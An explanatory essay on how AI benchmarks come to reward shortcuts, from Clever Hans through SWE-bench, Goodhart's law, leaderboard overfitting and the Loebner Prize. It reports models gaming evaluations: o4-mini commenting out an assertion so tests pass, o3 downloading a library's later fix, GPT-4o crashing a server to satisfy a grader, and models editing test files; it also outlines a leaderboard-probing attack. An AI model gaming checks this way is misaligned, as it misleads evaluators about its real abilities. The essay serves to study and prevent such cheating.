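# How AI benchmarks come to reward tricks instead of the ability they claim to measure

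## What a benchmark is and how a trick can earn its score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. People care about the score because they take it as a measure of some ability, such as understanding a text or repairing software. But a system can often raise its score by relying on features of the test that have nothing to do with that ability. Psychologists found the same problem more than a century ago when they tested a horse called Clever Hans.

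Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher who spent four years teaching him to count and calculate, rewarding him with carrots and bread. The horse answered questions by tapping a forefoot. He appeared to add, read, keep track of the calendar and recognise musical notes. In September 1904 thirteen people, including a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, signed a statement that they had found no deliberate tricks. They were right that there were none, but they also thought, wrongly, that they had ruled out the familiar kinds of unintentional signal.

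In *Clever Hans*, Stumpf's colleague Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments that settled the matter. The experimenters mainly varied whether the questioner knew the answer. They showed the horse cards with numbers on them, and in some trials they hid the card from everyone else present. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of trials when the questioner knew it and in 8% when nobody did. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 of 31 when the experimenters repeated them with the answers known.

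Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner, and in only 2 of the 35 in which he certainly could not. He was responding to the questioner's posture. The questioner leaned forward a little to watch the horse's foot, and Hans started tapping. At the right number the questioner's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Von Osten did not know he was doing this. Once Pfungst knew the signal, he could get any answer he liked. When he told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20.

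Pfungst showed, by signaling deliberately, that posture was enough to make Hans give an answer, right or wrong. The trials with blinders and hidden cards showed that Hans actually depended on it.

The case also illustrates the terms needed to discuss benchmarks. The *intended ability* is what a test's makers say its score measures, here arithmetic. An *incidental feature* is a property of the questions, the judges or the scoring that affects the score but is not part of that ability, such as the questioner's posture. A *shortcut* is a way to earn points that relies on an incidental feature. *Validity* is the degree to which a score supports a conclusion drawn from it about the ability, so it depends on the conclusion. Hans's tapping was excellent evidence that he could detect very small movements but poor evidence that he could add.

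### SWE-bench: a bug report, a patch and a set of tests

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair, from real bugs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users of a program report a problem there as an "issue". Somebody who fixes the problem submits a change to the code, called a pull request, and often adds tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves correctly. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

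For each task, a model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It writes a patch (a set of edits to the code) without seeing the tests used to score it. A program then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the original fix and must now pass. The second group passed both before and after it and must still pass, which checks that the patch has not broken something else. A task counts as resolved only if all of these tests pass, and the benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

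OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had checked by hand. In one task it describes, a user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, reported that the function kernS crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The hidden test runs the function on that input and checks the result. The developers gave this test the best possible rating because it accepts any correct repair. It would presumably also accept a patch that returned the expected expression for this one input and left the bug in place for all others.

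In 2023 the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks. By February 2026 the best score on the Verified subset was 80.9%. These scores depend partly on the software that finds relevant files for the model and lets it run commands. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 resolved between 2.7% and 28.3% of an easier subset, depending on which of these programs it ran in. So even when no trick is involved, a SWE-bench score is better evidence about the whole system than about the model alone.

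### When a cue beats an ability

A shortcut can let a system with none of the intended ability outscore one with a fair amount of it. Suppose a benchmark consists of two-choice questions, and an irrelevant cue, such as the length of the answers, points to the correct one 80% of the time. A system that reads only the cue scores 80%. Another system can solve half of the questions and guesses on the rest. It gets the first half right and, on average, half of the remainder, so it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, or 75%.

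A system that solves a share *s* of the questions and guesses on the rest scores *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. It must solve more than 60% of the questions to outscore the cue reader. An evaluator who tried to correct for guessing by using this formula to calculate *s* from the score would conclude that the cue reader solves 60% of the questions, although it solves none.

Real systems may well combine ability with shortcuts, which makes the score even harder to interpret. The table adds a system that solves half the questions and follows the cue on the other half, assuming the cue is equally reliable there. It also gives the scores on questions rewritten so that the cue is no better than a coin toss.

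| System | Cue agrees with the answer 80% of the time | Cue agrees 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the cue | 80% | 50% |
| Solves half, guesses the rest | 75% | 75% |
| Solves half, follows the cue on the rest | 90% | 75% |
| Solves 80%, guesses the rest | 90% | 90% |

The last two systems cannot be told apart by their scores on the original questions, although one can solve far more than the other. The difference shows only when the questions are changed, much as Hans's reliance on visual cues showed when he wore blinders.

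### Where a shortcut can enter

In this example the shortcut is in the questions themselves. Such cues help most when there are few possible answers, and much less when the answer is a working patch or a secret string. Cybench, for instance, is a set of hacking puzzles that each hide a secret string. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing centre, found that models often tried to guess the string from words and hints in the puzzle's description, but never succeeded.

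A model can also score higher because it has seen the test's problems or answers, either in training or during the test itself. SWE-bench's bugs and their fixes are public, so they can end up in training data. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), every leading model the company probed could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. When CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access, OpenAI's o3 model in some cases downloaded a newer version of the library it was supposed to repair and read the fix there. Answers can leak this way even if a benchmark is too new for any model to have trained on it.

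Publishing only the best result also raises a score without any change to the questions or the scorer. If ten systems each have an even chance of resolving any of 500 tasks, their scores will average 50%, but the best will typically score a little over 53%. A developer who publishes only that score gains about three points from luck.

The last place where a trick can enter is the scorer, which may be a program, another model or a person. The Loebner Prize, a contest for conversation programs that began in 1991, relied on human judges. SWE-bench is meant to reward repairing a bug, but its scorer checks whether a set of tests passes, and a model can sometimes pass them without making the repair. CAISI describes a task in which an assertion, a check inside the code, failed whenever certain keys and values overlapped. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates. OpenAI's o4-mini instead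 turned the assertion into a comment so that it no longer ran, and the tests passed.

Weak tests can have the same effect without any such trick. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. Human reviewers judged that in 9.4% of its tasks the tests checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. AI agents that reviewed the tasks put the figure at 4.1%. Counting other faults as well, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

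Scorers also reject correct answers. One SWE-bench Verified task concerns pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem but uses another name fails. Such tests lower the scores of capable models that haven't seen the original fix, which gives an advantage to models that saw it in training and know the name. OpenAI found evidence of this advantage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. On one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that parameter and roughly when Django had introduced it.

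### Cheating, and the difference between exploitable and exploited

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, give CAISI's definition of evaluation cheating. A model cheats when it exploits "a gap between what an evaluation task is intended to measure and its implementation" to solve the task in a way that undermines the measurement. They divide the cases they found into two types. In "solution contamination", a model gets information that improperly reveals the answer, as o3 did with its download. In "grader gaming", a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, as o4-mini did by disabling an assertion. Both types concern what a model does while taking the test, so the definition leaves out other shortcuts, such as a developer's choice of which results to publish.

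CAISI's *Background* explains that the validity of a measurement depends on whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, so the definition does not depend on what the model understood or meant. A model can also violate that intent without breaking a stated rule. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can attack a server through one specified software flaw. OpenAI's GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and the scoring program, which checked only whether the server was down, recorded a success. At the time, CAISI had not told models that they must use the specified flaw.

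The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating differently. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against the rules, and the model takes it to reach the goal by a route the task should not permit. AISI says the word need not imply an intention to deceive. Its definition includes failed attempts, which makes it suitable for studying behaviour, while CAISI's is suitable for studying scores, which failed attempts don't change. The two bodies' figures for "cheating" are therefore not directly comparable.

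A test is *exploitable* if a shortcut exists, and it has been *exploited* if a system being scored used one. Models sometimes try a shortcut and gain nothing, which is one reason to keep the two claims apart. In SWE-bench Verified, the code that models receive can include the project's version history, and some users of the benchmark discovered agents searching it for later changes. In its own records, CAISI found Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 looking at later changes too, but never at the fix for the bug it was working on. The history made the test exploitable, but CAISI had no evidence that it had raised Opus 4's score. Several models also edited the test files, which had no effect because the scorer restores those files before it runs them. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found nearly every model trying to recover the answer even in a setting where no answer could leak.

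Anyone can prove that a test is exploitable by building something that beats it with a trick. Proving that a particular system exploited it requires examining that system, either by reading the record of what it did or by removing the incidental feature and seeing whether its score falls. CAISI read such records and traced between 0.1% and 4.8% of runs to successful cheating, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating. These figures are lower bounds. It is harder to show that a model succeeded because it had memorised the answer. A model that can recite a fix has certainly seen it, but might have been able to solve the task anyway. The 31 near-impossible tasks are stronger evidence, because ability alone is unlikely to explain success on them.

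### Unexpected methods that are not shortcuts

A solution can surprise a benchmark's makers without being a trick. Jimenez and colleagues considered it an advantage of SWE-bench that models may write patches quite unlike the original fix. To tell whether a solution is a trick, it helps to ask whether the method would still work in the situation the test is supposed to represent. An unusual repair would still work there, but copying the fix from a later version of the library would not, because a programmer facing an unsolved bug has no later version to copy from.

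CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* applies this reasoning to hacking tests. CAISI allows models to download and inspect the source code of the software they are attacking, since human security researchers often do the same, and it considers consulting documentation legitimate. It does not allow them to look up a published attack on the flaw being tested. Rules that are too strict can also make a score misleading, because a model barred from methods that any professional would use may score below what it could do in practice.

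Some cases are hard to classify as trick or ability. Knowing Django well is surely part of being able to repair it, and a good programmer might have read its release notes. But when the notes describe a feature that did not yet exist in the code under repair, a model that knows them already has part of the answer. Evaluators also do not always agree on the basic conditions of a test. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. It found no clear preferred setting in the benchmark's documentation, so it learned of the difference only by reading records that other evaluators had posted. It has since decided to run its coding tests entirely offline.

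## Theory: why a score means less once people compete for it

A test can contain shortcuts even if nobody cares about the result. When people compete for high scores, they have a reason to look for those shortcuts, which can weaken the link between score and ability. An economist writing about monetary policy and a psychologist writing about schools described this problem in the 1970s.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

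Around 1970, Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England on monetary policy, studied how the amount of money that people and firms hold depends on incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used his work to argue for dropping its direct limits on bank lending and relying on interest rates instead. Banks then competed for deposits by offering much better interest, and the quantity of money grew far faster than the relationship predicted. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that his equation failed within a couple of years. Similar equations were failing in most developed countries, and almost everywhere the worst failure was for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

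Goodhart made this point as a joke, in a footnote to a paper for a 1975 conference in Australia. His law, as usually worded, is that a regularity found in statistics "will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it in order to control something. For a benchmark, the regularity is that systems with higher scores tend to have more of the intended ability.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, came to a similar conclusion in the same decade. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of his examples, which is close to what now worries benchmark makers, a school programme in Texarkana paid contractors according to how much each pupil's test score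 rose, and the contractors taught the answers to specific questions on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal was to improve scores on that test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators while teachers aimed at general competence, but lost that value once the scores became the goal.

People usually quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is catchier than the originals but more absolute. Campbell's "the more ... the more" is probably a better guide to benchmarks, because a score can lose only some of its value.

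### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a metric can diverge from a goal. They start with someone who cares about the goal but can see only the metric, and so selects whatever has a high value on it. For a benchmark, the goal is to find systems with the ability it claims to measure, and the metric is the score.

The *regressional* mechanism arises because scores include some error, so anyone who picks the highest scorers will tend to pick systems whose errors happened to raise their scores, even if nobody acts in bad faith. The lucky winner among ten equally good systems, from the previous section, is an extreme case, and a developer who publishes only the best of many private versions benefits in the same way. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency*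 (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, describes it as the easiest of the mechanisms to correct, because the correction is a standard application of Bayes' rule.

The *extremal* mechanism appears when scores move into a range where the old relationship between score and ability no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to an instrument that measures wind speed correctly up to the speed it was built for and reads too low above it. The SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests require a name the task description doesn't mention cause a similar problem. These tasks hardly matter while models are weak, because the models fail them anyway and a higher score mostly means more repaired bugs. But once a model can solve nearly all of the fair tasks, any large further gain has to come from the unfair ones, where having seen the original fix may help more than programming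 skill. Experience with weaker models would give little warning of this.

In the *causal* mechanism, someone raises the score without improving the ability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimised against a learned scoring model, gives a hypothetical example. Suppose informative answers tend to be both longer and better. Length then predicts quality, and a scoring model may learn to reward it. If a benchmark uses such a model, a developer can raise a chatbot's score by making its answers longer without adding information, but the answers will be no better. Length predicts quality only as long as nobody pads the answers.

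The *adversarial* mechanism involves a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. In benchmarking, the second party is usually a developer who wants a high rank and can get it through any of the other three mechanisms. It can also be the model. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect the models it studied to be capable of actively manipulating their scores, but considered it plausible that later models would be. OpenAI's o4-mini seems to have done this when it disabled an assertion so that SWE-bench's tests would pass.

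### The simplest case in numbers

The regressional mechanism is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a system's score *S* is the sum of its ability *A*, measured in points, and an incidental part *I* that contains everything else affecting the score:

*S* = *A* + *I*

Suppose also that *A* and *I* are independent of each other and that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. An evaluator sees *S* and wants to estimate *A*. With normal distributions, the best estimate rises in a straight line with the score, and the slope of that line is the covariance of *A* and *S* divided by the variance of *S*. Because *A* and *I* are independent, the covariance is simply var(*A*), and the variance of *S* is var(*A*) + var(*I*). This gives

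expected ability lead = score lead × var(*A*) / (var(*A*) + var(*I*))

where a "lead" is the distance above the average system. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. A system that scores 20 points above average is then, on average, only 10 points more able.

Now suppose competition doubles the standard deviation of the incidental part, perhaps because some developers tune their systems to the test much more than others. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it quadruples, and the fraction falls to 1/(1 + 4), or one fifth. The same 20-point lead now corresponds to an expected ability lead of 4 points.

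But the published scores will look more impressive because they are also more spread out. The table shows a system two standard deviations above the average score, or roughly in the top 2% of entries.

| | Before competition | After competition |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of ability | 10 points | 10 points |
| Standard deviation of the incidental part | 10 points | 20 points |
| Share of a score lead that reflects ability | 1/2 | 1/5 |
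| Score lead of the system | 28 points | 45 points |
| Its expected ability lead | 14 points | 9 points |

The incidental part of a score distorts the ranking only to the extent that it varies between systems. If every developer gained five points from the same trick, the gaps between systems would stay the same and the ranking would be as informative as before. But comparisons with last year's scores, or with human scores, would be off by five points.

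In this model, a higher score always means a higher expected ability, however large the incidental part of the score becomes. Choosing the top-scoring system is therefore still the best policy, even if its lead comes mostly from luck or tuning. So in the simplest case, Strathern's wording is too strong.

The conclusion depends on the bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum with other distributions. If the error follows a power law, which makes very large values much more common than a bell curve does, and its tail is thicker than the goal's, the highest scores can be *negatively* correlated with the goal. A crude example shows how this could happen on a benchmark. Suppose systems' abilities are spread evenly between 40 and 80, and each system's score equals its ability unless it has seen the answers. One system in twenty, regardless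 of ability, has seen them and scores 95. These systems have an average ability of 60, while those that score between 75 and 80 have an average ability of 77.5. An evaluator who picked a system that scored 95 would usually do worse than one who picked a system that scored between 75 and 80.

### Learning a hidden test from its scores

Keeping the answers secret prevents contestants from copying them. But each score reveals a little about the answers, and this information can add up if the organiser uses the same hidden test many times.

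This is a practical problem for Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants typically receive the test questions without the answers and send in a list of predictions, and a public leaderboard shows how well each list did. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on such a leaderboard that does not involve reading the questions at all. Suppose the leaderboard uses *n* questions and every answer is either 0 or 1. The attacker proceeds as follows:

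1. Submit *k* lists of random answers.
2. Look at the score of each list.
3. Keep the lists that got at least half of the answers right.
4. For each question, take the answer that the majority of the kept lists give, and submit the result.

With 10,000 questions, most random lists score within a point of 50%. The lists the attacker keeps were slightly lucky and average about 50.4%. A majority vote combines the small advantages of hundreds of these lists. If the attacker submits 1,000 random lists and keeps about 500, the final list will score around 57%. It would still score 50% on new questions, because the attacker has only learned about the answers to this test.

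The attack works because the last submission depends on the earlier scores. If a contestant wrote all 1,000 random lists in advance and reported only the best, that list would typically score about 51.6%. Blum and Hardt give a standard bound for submissions fixed in advance. The probability that any of the *k* scores differs from the submission's true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2*k* exp(−2ε²*n*). For this probability to stay at a small fixed level, ε has to grow roughly like √(log *k* / *n*), whereas the error under the attack grows like √(*k*/*n*).

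With *k* = 1,000 and *n* = 10,000, the two expressions come to about 0.03 and 0.3. The expressions leave out constant factors, so these values do not match the inflation of 1.6 and 7 points in the examples, but they show how differently the errors grow. Quadrupling the number of submissions would double the second value and raise the first by only about a tenth.

Blum and Hardt also simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The attack strongly inflated the public score, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%. Kaggle uses a separate set of questions for the final ranking, which protects that ranking but not the public one. It also limits how often contestants can submit, and rounds scores to five decimal places. The rounding does not stop the attack, which still works when the reported scores are off by as much as 1/√*n*,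 or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 questions.

Random answers would be useless on SWE-bench, where a random patch repairs nothing. But a developer who repeatedly changes a system, checks its score and keeps the changes that raise it is following a similar procedure. Some of those changes improve the system, while others only fit it to the particular questions on the test. Fitting a system to one test set through repeated feedback is called *adaptive overfitting*, and it can happen even if the developer doesn't intend to game the test.

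### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to give contestants less feedback. Their method, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it is clearly better than the last one:

1. The organiser chooses a step size η, such as one percentage point.
2. The organiser scores each submission on the hidden questions without showing the result.
3. If the score beats the contestant's previous best by more than η, the contestant sees it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, and it becomes the new best.
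4. Otherwise the contestant sees the previous best again.

Someone who submits 1,000 random lists will now see the same number nearly every time, and cannot tell most of the lucky lists from the unlucky ones.

The proof relies on the small number of possible improvements. A score lies between 0 and 1, so it can rise by η only about 1/η times. A list of which submissions improved the score, and what the new scores were, captures everything the contestant has learned. There are relatively few such lists, so there are relatively few submissions the contestant could end up making. Blum and Hardt apply the bound for submissions fixed in advance to all these possible submissions at once.

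A smaller η makes the reported scores more precise but allows more feedback. With the best η, the error is at most of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). For 10,000 questions, again ignoring constants, this is about 0.12 with 1,000 submissions and only 0.13 with a million. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log *k* / *n*). This is lower than the Ladder's bound, so a better guarantee might be possible.

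The guarantee covers only the best result so far, so a contestant may never learn how good the other submissions were. This restriction makes the method possible, because under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient method can give accurate scores for many more than *n*² submissions if each may depend on earlier scores.

A step of 12 points would also make a leaderboard useless in a close contest, so Blum and Hardt designed a version that sets the step automatically. It compares the new submission with the previous best question by question, and reports the new score if the improvement is larger than the standard error of the difference. They describe this test as mainly heuristic, but in their simulation it kept the inflation small even when they adapted the attack to it.

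Contestants can partly get around the Ladder by opening several accounts, each with its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts would require about ten times as many questions as one.

### The reusable holdout

Researchers can overfit to a hidden test even when there is no leaderboard or competitor. They commonly develop a system on one set of data, the training set, and check it on another, the holdout. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that they can overfit to the holdout if they use it more than once.

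In their experiment, they generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could truly predict the label with more than 50% accuracy. They then found the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. It scored over 63% on both sets. The holdout was no longer an independent check because they had already used it to choose attributes.

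Dwork and colleagues' solution is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the researcher's access to the holdout. When the researcher asks how well something works, the algorithm calculates the result on both the training set and the holdout. If the results differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, it returns the training result, and the researcher learns only that the two are close. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout result with noise added and counts that answer toward a fixed limit. It stops answering once it reaches the limit.

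The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics without revealing much about any individual record. Here the records are the holdout examples. The number of queries the method can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows no faster than roughly the square of that size. A researcher can therefore check many ideas that work equally well on the training and holdout sets, but far fewer that work well only on the training set.

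In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and gave accuracies correct to within about four points. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the attributes a real link to the label, the researcher using Thresholdout could still build a good classifier. Dwork and colleagues used less cautious settings than their proof requires, so these results show that the method can work in practice, but the formal guarantee does not cover them. The method also needs a training set from the same source as the hidden questions, which a public benchmark may not have.

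### What the theory leaves open

Both methods protect an estimate of how well a system would do on further questions from the same source. Even an accurate estimate can be a poor measure of ability. The cue reader from the previous section would also score about 80% on hidden questions written the same way, and the Ladder would report that score correctly.

The theory also doesn't show how often any of this happens. Blum and Hardt's attack proves that an ordinary leaderboard can be exploited, but not that any contestant has done it. The variance formula gives a precise answer only if we already know how much of the variation in scores is incidental, and we can't learn that from the scores alone. If the scores have a standard deviation of 14 points, ability might account for nearly all of that spread or almost none.

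Some evidence suggests that the worst case is uncommon. Blum and Hardt point out that people who use a test only to check whether their latest version clearly beats the previous one are, in effect, already following the Ladder. They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest in which 200 teams predicted the quality of photographs. The ranking barely changed, because there had been little overfitting to the ordinary leaderboard. Researchers who later rebuilt well-known tests with new questions also found less overfitting than the theory allows.

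## Contests with human judges: the Loebner Prize and later Turing tests

Some tests use a human judge as the scorer. In the best known, the Turing test, the judge holds a written conversation and decides whether the other party is human, and that decision is the score. A judge can explore far more than a program could check, but the judge's beliefs about people and computers also affect the result. The test's history includes some of the earliest arguments about what a system can gain from a scorer's beliefs alone.

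### The Turing test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. In its original form, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version most researchers use today, the interrogator talks to a person and a computer and has to pick out the person. The computer passes if interrogators do no better than chance.

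Turing chose conversation because questions and answers can cover almost any field of human activity. A machine that passes the test counts as intelligent, but one that fails may still be intelligent and simply unlike a person. In the same paper, Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes of questioning. Some later organisers mistook this prediction for a pass mark.

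If a contest is meant to measure intelligence, anything else that makes a judge guess "human" is an incidental feature. Several such features appeared in the first large public contest.

### The 1991 contest

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, established the Loebner Prize, and the psychologist Robert Epstein organised the first contest at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist and one of the referees, recounts in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that the prize committee, led by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, spent almost two years on the rules. Its members knew that no program of the time could pass the test as Turing described it, so they made it easier. Each terminal had a single topic, and the judges had to keep to it and talk as they naturally would with another person, without "trickery or guile".

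The committee advertised in a newspaper for judges and chose ten people with no special expertise in computer science. It planned ten terminals, with programs behind six and people behind four. But three of the computers for the human participants did not work, and after almost two hours of attempted repairs the contest went ahead with two people. The organisers also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven to meet press deadlines.

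Each judge ranked the eight terminals from least to most human-like, then drew a line between those they thought were programs and those they thought were people. The average ranks decided the prize, and the lines were only for information. On average, the judges ranked both people as more human-like than all six programs. Joseph Weintraub won $1,500 for the highest-ranked program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation".

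Ten judges made 60 judgments of programs, and in eight of them they mistook a program for a person. Five of those mistakes were about Weintraub's program, so half the judges thought it was human. Two were about a program by Kenneth Colby that discussed relationship problems, and one was about a program that posed as a seven-year-old.

The judges also mistook people for programs. Shieber counted three judges who thought Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, was a computer, and at least one thought so because she knew too much about the subject. Epstein counted only two judges who mistook a person for a program. By Shieber's figures, the judges were wrong in 3 of 20 judgments about people (15%) and 8 of 60 about programs (13%).

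One rule made judges more likely to call a program human. The organisers had told them that at least two terminals were people and at least two were programs. Once only two people were left, a judge who followed this rule and mistook a person for a program also had to call a program human. But a judge could call a program human and still be right about both people.

Epstein replied that two judges had ignored the instruction and put only one terminal on the human side, and that the rule could have forced a mistake in only two cases. He added that three of the five judges who took Weintraub's program for a person had ranked it above one or both of the real people. Shieber answered that the two forced mistakes were exactly his point, but six of the eight errors remain without them.

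### Keyword replies and whimsy

The programs were crude, and anyone who knew about computers could easily tell them from the people. One judge told Weintraub's program that the weather was unpleasant and asked for a joke to lift the clouds. The reply began, "Everybody talks about the weather but nobody seems to do much about it." The program had apparently matched the word "weather" or "clouds" to a stock sentence. It then swapped the pronouns in the judge's remark about being ready for some fun and put "Why do you need to tell me" in front of it.

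This method fails on any sentence with an unexpected structure. When the judge complained that the program was trying to make things difficult and added "aren't you?", the program replied with a question that ended "difficult for you aren't i?" When another judge made a long remark about the whimsy of poets, the program repeated nearly all of it after the words "How do you know".

Such replies should have given the program away, but whimsical conversation is a style rather than a subject, and nonsense is acceptable in that style. Ignored questions and mangled sentences fit the advertised style, and when the program happened to give an apt reply, the judge could take it for wit.

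After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later. Shieber pointed out that this counted as trickery under the rules, so Weintraub suggested asking the same question several times, but that counted as trickery too. The judges therefore weren't allowed to use the checks that the program's own author expected to work. Shieber called the entry an "artful dodge" and thought it deserved to win.

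The transcripts leave little doubt that Weintraub's program won its five votes without the ability the contest was meant to test. They don't show how many of those votes it owed to its topic, because nobody ran the same program under an ordinary topic with the same judges. Weintraub won again in 1992 with "men vs. women", though Shieber thought he had used the same strategy under a new label. He won a third time with "liberal or conservative". At that contest, according to Teacher Magazine's *Answers* (1994), judges mistook two of the five human participants for programs. Weintraub had only two rival programs in each of these later contests, so the wins are weak evidence, but his program could evidently win without whimsy as its official topic.

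### ELIZA and PARRY

Weintraub's methods were about twenty-five years old. Joseph Weizenbaum, who later sat on the prize committee, wrote the program ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1964 and 1966. It picked out parts of what the user typed and used a script to turn them into a reply. Its best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who encourages patients to talk by reflecting their own statements back to them.

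*How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1997) reproduces a conversation in which a woman told ELIZA that her boyfriend had made her come there. ELIZA answered, "Your boyfriend made you come here". When she mentioned her mother, it asked to hear more about her family. ELIZA played a therapist, who can say these things while knowing nothing about the patient, so the role concealed how little the program knew. People's reactions to ELIZA disturbed Weizenbaum, who had written it. His secretary demanded to be left alone with the program, and some psychiatrists believed it could become an almost fully automatic therapy.

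Colby, who wrote the 1991 program about relationships, had earlier built PARRY, which simulated a paranoid patient. PARRY was more elaborate than ELIZA, since it tracked the conversation and its own simulated mood and gave angrier replies if the interviewer provoked it. In an experiment published in 1972, Colby and his colleagues gave psychiatrists transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients and asked them to pick out the simulation. The psychiatrists did no better than chance.

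Colby wanted to test a theory of paranoia by building it into a program. The result supports the theory less than it first appears to. Real paranoid patients often give unresponsive or irrelevant answers, so a program that fails to follow the conversation can look like a patient. The judges' expertise did not prevent this confusion and may have made it worse, since a psychiatrist expects a paranoid patient to be evasive. The psychiatrists also worked from transcripts, so they could not ask questions of their own.

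Weizenbaum replied with a parody. In 1974 he announced his own model of infantile autism, which responded just as he said a patient would, "not at all". It ran on a typewriter with no computer attached. His picture of autism was crude, but he was right that a test can't tell a good model of the mind from an empty one if the behaviour to be imitated carries almost no information. Shieber used the name "PARRY's finesse" for the general strategy of choosing a character who would plausibly behave the way the program does when it fails. Examples include a whimsical talker and a seven-year-old.

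### Shieber's argument against the prize

Shieber thought better rules would not have fixed the contest, and he used an example from aviation to explain why. In 1959 the British industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure of eight. Nobody was actively building such aircraft, but the science they needed, from aerodynamics to physiology, was already well understood. The prize gave people a reason to combine that knowledge, and the Gossamer Condor won in 1977.

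Shieber concluded that a technology prize needs a clear purpose and a task just beyond what people can already do. He thought the Loebner Prize had neither. Loebner had complained that people discussed AI but "nobody was doing anything about it", although the American Association for Artificial Intelligence had several thousand members. The full Turing test was also far beyond any technique of the time.

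The committee had tried to make the test feasible by limiting the topics. Shieber objected that this restricts the domain, or subject matter, without restricting the task, which is what the system has to do. Within the domain of finance, for example, machines could already handle withdrawals from an account, but only people could reliably take dictation of a request to transfer funds. An open conversation about burgundy still requires most of the abilities that any open conversation requires. Shieber compared the topic limits to asking Charles Babbage, the designer of early mechanical computers, for a machine that multiplied only even numbers, which would have been no easier to build than one that multiplied all numbers.

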